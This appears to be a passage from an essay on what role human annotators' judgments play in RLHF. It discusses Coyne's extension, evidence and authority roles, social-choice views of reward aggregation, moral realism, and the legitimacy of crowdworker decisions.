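The 15% comes from counting the doctors as 1% of users and the other seven annotators as the remaining 99%, although seven people are far too few for a good estimate. If the annotators were extending the designers' judgment, these calculations wouldn't settle the question, because the designers could say what they think of the plan themselves.

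A latent-class model suits the medical question because fasting for ten days has the same effects however anyone votes. Its 99% is not an estimate of public opinion. Using the model to decide what the chatbot may do assumes that one answer is correct and that certain people are best at finding it, and people voting on a policy may dispute both assumptions. The doctors know more about the risks of fasting, but they don't necessarily know better how much risk an adult should be free to take. A developer could show everyone the doctors' estimate before the vote, as a jury hears an expert witness, without giving doctors extra votes.

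### How published projects mix the roles

Coyne found examples of all three roles in well-known papers on RLHF and related methods, judging mainly by how the researchers explained their choices. InstructGPT is the clearest case of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and preferred applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. But they also asked applicants how well they could recognise speech that was sensitive for different groups, which makes more sense if annotators are meant to know things the designers don't.

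Coyne classes Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants as using annotators' judgments as evidence. The researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, did not filter workers by agreement, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. But they also discussed hard cases with the workers on Slack, which mixed the researchers' own opinions into the evidence. Coyne's classification is debatable, since letting people decide what "harmful" means could also be a way of giving them authority.

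Jury learning is Coyne's main example of authority, because Gordon and colleagues say openly that someone has to choose whose views count. But in their system, the developer makes that choice by allocating the seats. The jurors have authority only if the developer can't keep changing the jury until it gives the verdict the developer wants.

Annotators' judgments can serve as both evidence and authority, as a jury's verdict does. People obey the verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because of how courts select jurors. Judgments can also be both evidence and an extension of the designers' judgment when designers want annotators to track some outside standard. Extension and authority can't be combined, because annotators have no independent say if designers choose them for agreeing and overrule them when they disagree.

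Coyne identifies three problems with incoherent mixtures. Parts of a project can work against each other, as when a developer wants to learn community standards but removes annotators who disagree with the staff. Vague instructions can lead annotators to answer different questions. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and one might have applied company policy while another followed their own conscience. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why agreement is often low, but doesn't test the idea. Finally, a company can claim that experts or the public shaped its chatbot when it kept control itself, which makes it look less responsible for any harm than it is.

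### Aggregation as a choice between values

When annotators hold different values, training a reward model involves resolving conflicts between them as well as estimating what they think. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that studies this problem using social choice theory, the mathematics of turning many people's preferences into one decision. An earlier position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), argues that the theory should also guide which people give feedback and what form it takes.

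Seen this way, every method of aggregation is a voting rule. A Bradley–Terry model trained on all the votes ranks replies by Borda count, as the example with three replies showed. According to Halpern and colleagues, training on majority labels instead leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win. Borda favours replies that are acceptable to many people, which critics say rewards blandness, while Copeland lets a narrow majority win every contest. Neither rule is more accurate, so the choice depends on whether the developer cares more about avoiding replies that some people hate or giving most people what they prefer.

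Voting rules can also have faults that nobody would choose. In the earlier example, adding reply C to the data made B win instead of A under Borda. Adding a copy of B with a spelling mistake would have the same effect if everyone ranked it just below B. Halpern and colleagues think this problem is especially likely with language models, because they often produce the same answer in slightly different words.

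A harder question is whether every vote should count equally. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) discuss the principle of anonymity, under which a voter's identity makes no difference to the result, so no one's vote can carry more weight. They doubt that this principle always suits AI, since a system may affect some people much more than others.

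Suppose 5% of users have had an eating disorder and all of them want the chatbot to refuse to give the fasting plan, while the other 95% favour allowing it by 60 to 40. With equal votes, 57% of users favour allowing it. If the votes of people who have had an eating disorder counted four times as much, the chatbot would refuse. The argument for extra weight is that these users have far more to lose. The argument against it is that someone, probably working for the developer, has to define the group and choose the weight, which gives designers more room to get the result they want than equal votes would.

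Majority rule is also harder to defend if the same people always lose. Bachmann and colleagues describe a principle of proportionality, under which a group that makes up 20% of the people should be able to influence at least 20% of the decisions. Soft labels may seem to guarantee this, because they record the minority's share of the vote. But the result also depends on how strongly the chatbot trains on the reward. Under ideal training, the probability of reply *y* is

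$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where π<sub>base</sub> is the starting model and β is larger when the penalty for moving away from it is weaker. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A, so that soft labels put its score ln 4 above B's, and the starting model is equally likely to give either reply. With β = 1, the chatbot gives A 80% of the time, exactly matching the vote. With β = 5, it gives A 99.9% of the time. A developer can therefore record a minority's votes faithfully and still produce a chatbot that ignores them. Matching the vote isn't always fair either, since few people on either side would want a chatbot that gave out a dangerous fasting plan at random to one user in five.

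### Are moral judgments evidence?

Coyne's scheme allows annotators to give evidence about moral facts, if there are any. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, it may be wrong to keep telling the father with dementia that his wife has died, even if all ten annotators recommend it. Each item then has one true class again, so a latent-class model has something to estimate. This is the best defence of using such a model for moral questions, and it has some intuitive support. Most people today think that societies that accepted slavery were mistaken, not that they had different preferences.

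Realism restores the assumption of a single truth, but not the latent-class model's other assumptions. A model fitted to the opinions of a society that accepted slavery would have rated abolitionists as poor annotators. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, points out that a vote on physics would produce "folk physics", and a vote on morality might likewise produce only "folk morality". Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine arguments that the evolutionary origins of our values cast doubt on them as guides to the truth. If evolution gave nearly everyone the same moral blind spots, agreement among annotators would not reveal them. Experts could not supply a reference standard either, because people who disagree about morality often disagree about what counts as good evidence for a moral claim.

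A developer who treats votes as moral evidence should keep the probabilities. Suppose the votes suggest a 40% chance that it is wrong to give out the fasting plan. If wrongly giving it is five times as bad as wrongly refusing it, the expected harm is 0.4 × 5 = 2 for giving it and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for refusing. The chatbot should therefore refuse, even though giving the plan is probably fine.

Even if there are moral facts, a compromise may still be appropriate. In Robinson's example, some people support a seat belt law because it saves lives, and others oppose it because it restricts freedom. We can be unsure which side is right and still be confident that a fair vote is the right way to settle the matter. Robinson concludes that developers should choose the approach with the least risk of serious moral error, and that the best approach will vary from case to case.

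People who want the public to decide can't easily defend this by treating its votes as evidence of what is morally right. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) note that Condorcet's theorem requires a correct answer, but people often call for a vote because they doubt that one exists or that anyone can identify it. Moral experts could also vote among themselves and appeal to the same theorem.

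### Can paid annotators have authority?

Coyne argues that a representative group of crowdworkers could have authority over the company that pays them if the designers agreed to be bound by the group's decisions, though no individual crowdworker does. A government does something similar when it sets up an independent agency to supervise it. Being paid doesn't rule out such authority, since jurors and members of parliament are also paid.

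Ordinary annotation falls well short of these conditions. InstructGPT's contractors were not a sample of the public, and the researchers had screened them for agreement. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) observes that developers routinely treat annotators as interchangeable instruments for collecting "objective" labels. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that RLHF provides neither enough evidence to support controversial outputs nor political legitimacy for them. Steingrüber and Baum reply that this misunderstands the purpose of RLHF, which they see as a technique for putting values into a system, whether experts or the public choose those values.

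Their reply suggests an easier route to legitimacy: a representative body could decide on the rules, and paid annotators could apply them to individual responses. The annotators would be extending that body's judgment instead of the company's, so they would need no authority of their own, and checking their agreement would make sense again. Coyne describes a similar arrangement in Collective Constitutional AI, where members of the public choose the principles and a language model applies them.

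Even a representative vote needs justification for its rules, such as who may take part and how votes count, and people can reasonably disagree about those rules. How much justification a developer needs depends partly on whether users can go elsewhere. Steingrüber and Baum compare an assistant that refuses to buy meat to a shop that sells only vegan food. Neither coerces people who can easily use an alternative, but the assistant would become coercive if it were the only practical way to shop. The case for a public vote is therefore stronger for a dominant chatbot than for one with many competitors.

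### Splitting the task

Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and choosing a role for each. Designers could decide on tone themselves, experts could check medical facts, a representative sample could report what the community finds offensive, and an authorised panel could decide how the chatbot handles political controversies. Steingrüber and Baum suggest dividing the work on a single question between the public and experts. For example, the public could list the relevant reasons and experts could add any that the public missed.

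In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues report an experiment showing that such divisions can change the answers. They wrote fictional rules for office clothing, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule banned anything with at least one of three features, such as a high sugar content. Some participants said only whether each feature was present, and a program then applied the rule. Others saw the rule and judged whether the item broke it. Each of the four sets had 2,000 items, and 20 people judged every item in each way.

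People who directly judged whether the rule was broken found fewer violations, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and by less than 8 for clothing and comments. The program's strict logic can't fully explain this, because people who had seen the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Perhaps they were reluctant to say that a skirt was short when that meant its wearer had broken a rule. Telling the other participants what the judgments were for did not remove the difference.

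The evidence is weaker for comments, which most resemble chatbot replies. The two groups' judgments differed significantly on 37.8% of meals but only 3.5% of comments, and the test could flag up to 5% of items by chance. The figure for comments rose to about 10% when the researchers gave more context to the people who labelled features.

Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that judging whether something breaks a rule can't be neatly divided into finding facts and applying the rule. Coyne's proposal mostly separates different qualities of a reply, so their conclusion doesn't rule it out, but does suggest that a program shouldn't combine the parts mechanically. For the fasting plan, doctors could estimate the risk of injury and a poll could measure what users think. A representative panel could then see both results and judge the whole reply, instead of setting a risk threshold in advance for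 a program to apply.

Someone must also decide how much weight to give each quality when they conflict, for instance when the most accurate reply is also the most offensive. Coyne accepts that splitting the task doesn't settle the weights and that they raise the same question of roles. The weights could reflect the designers' preferences, evidence about what users value, or a decision by people with the authority to make it.
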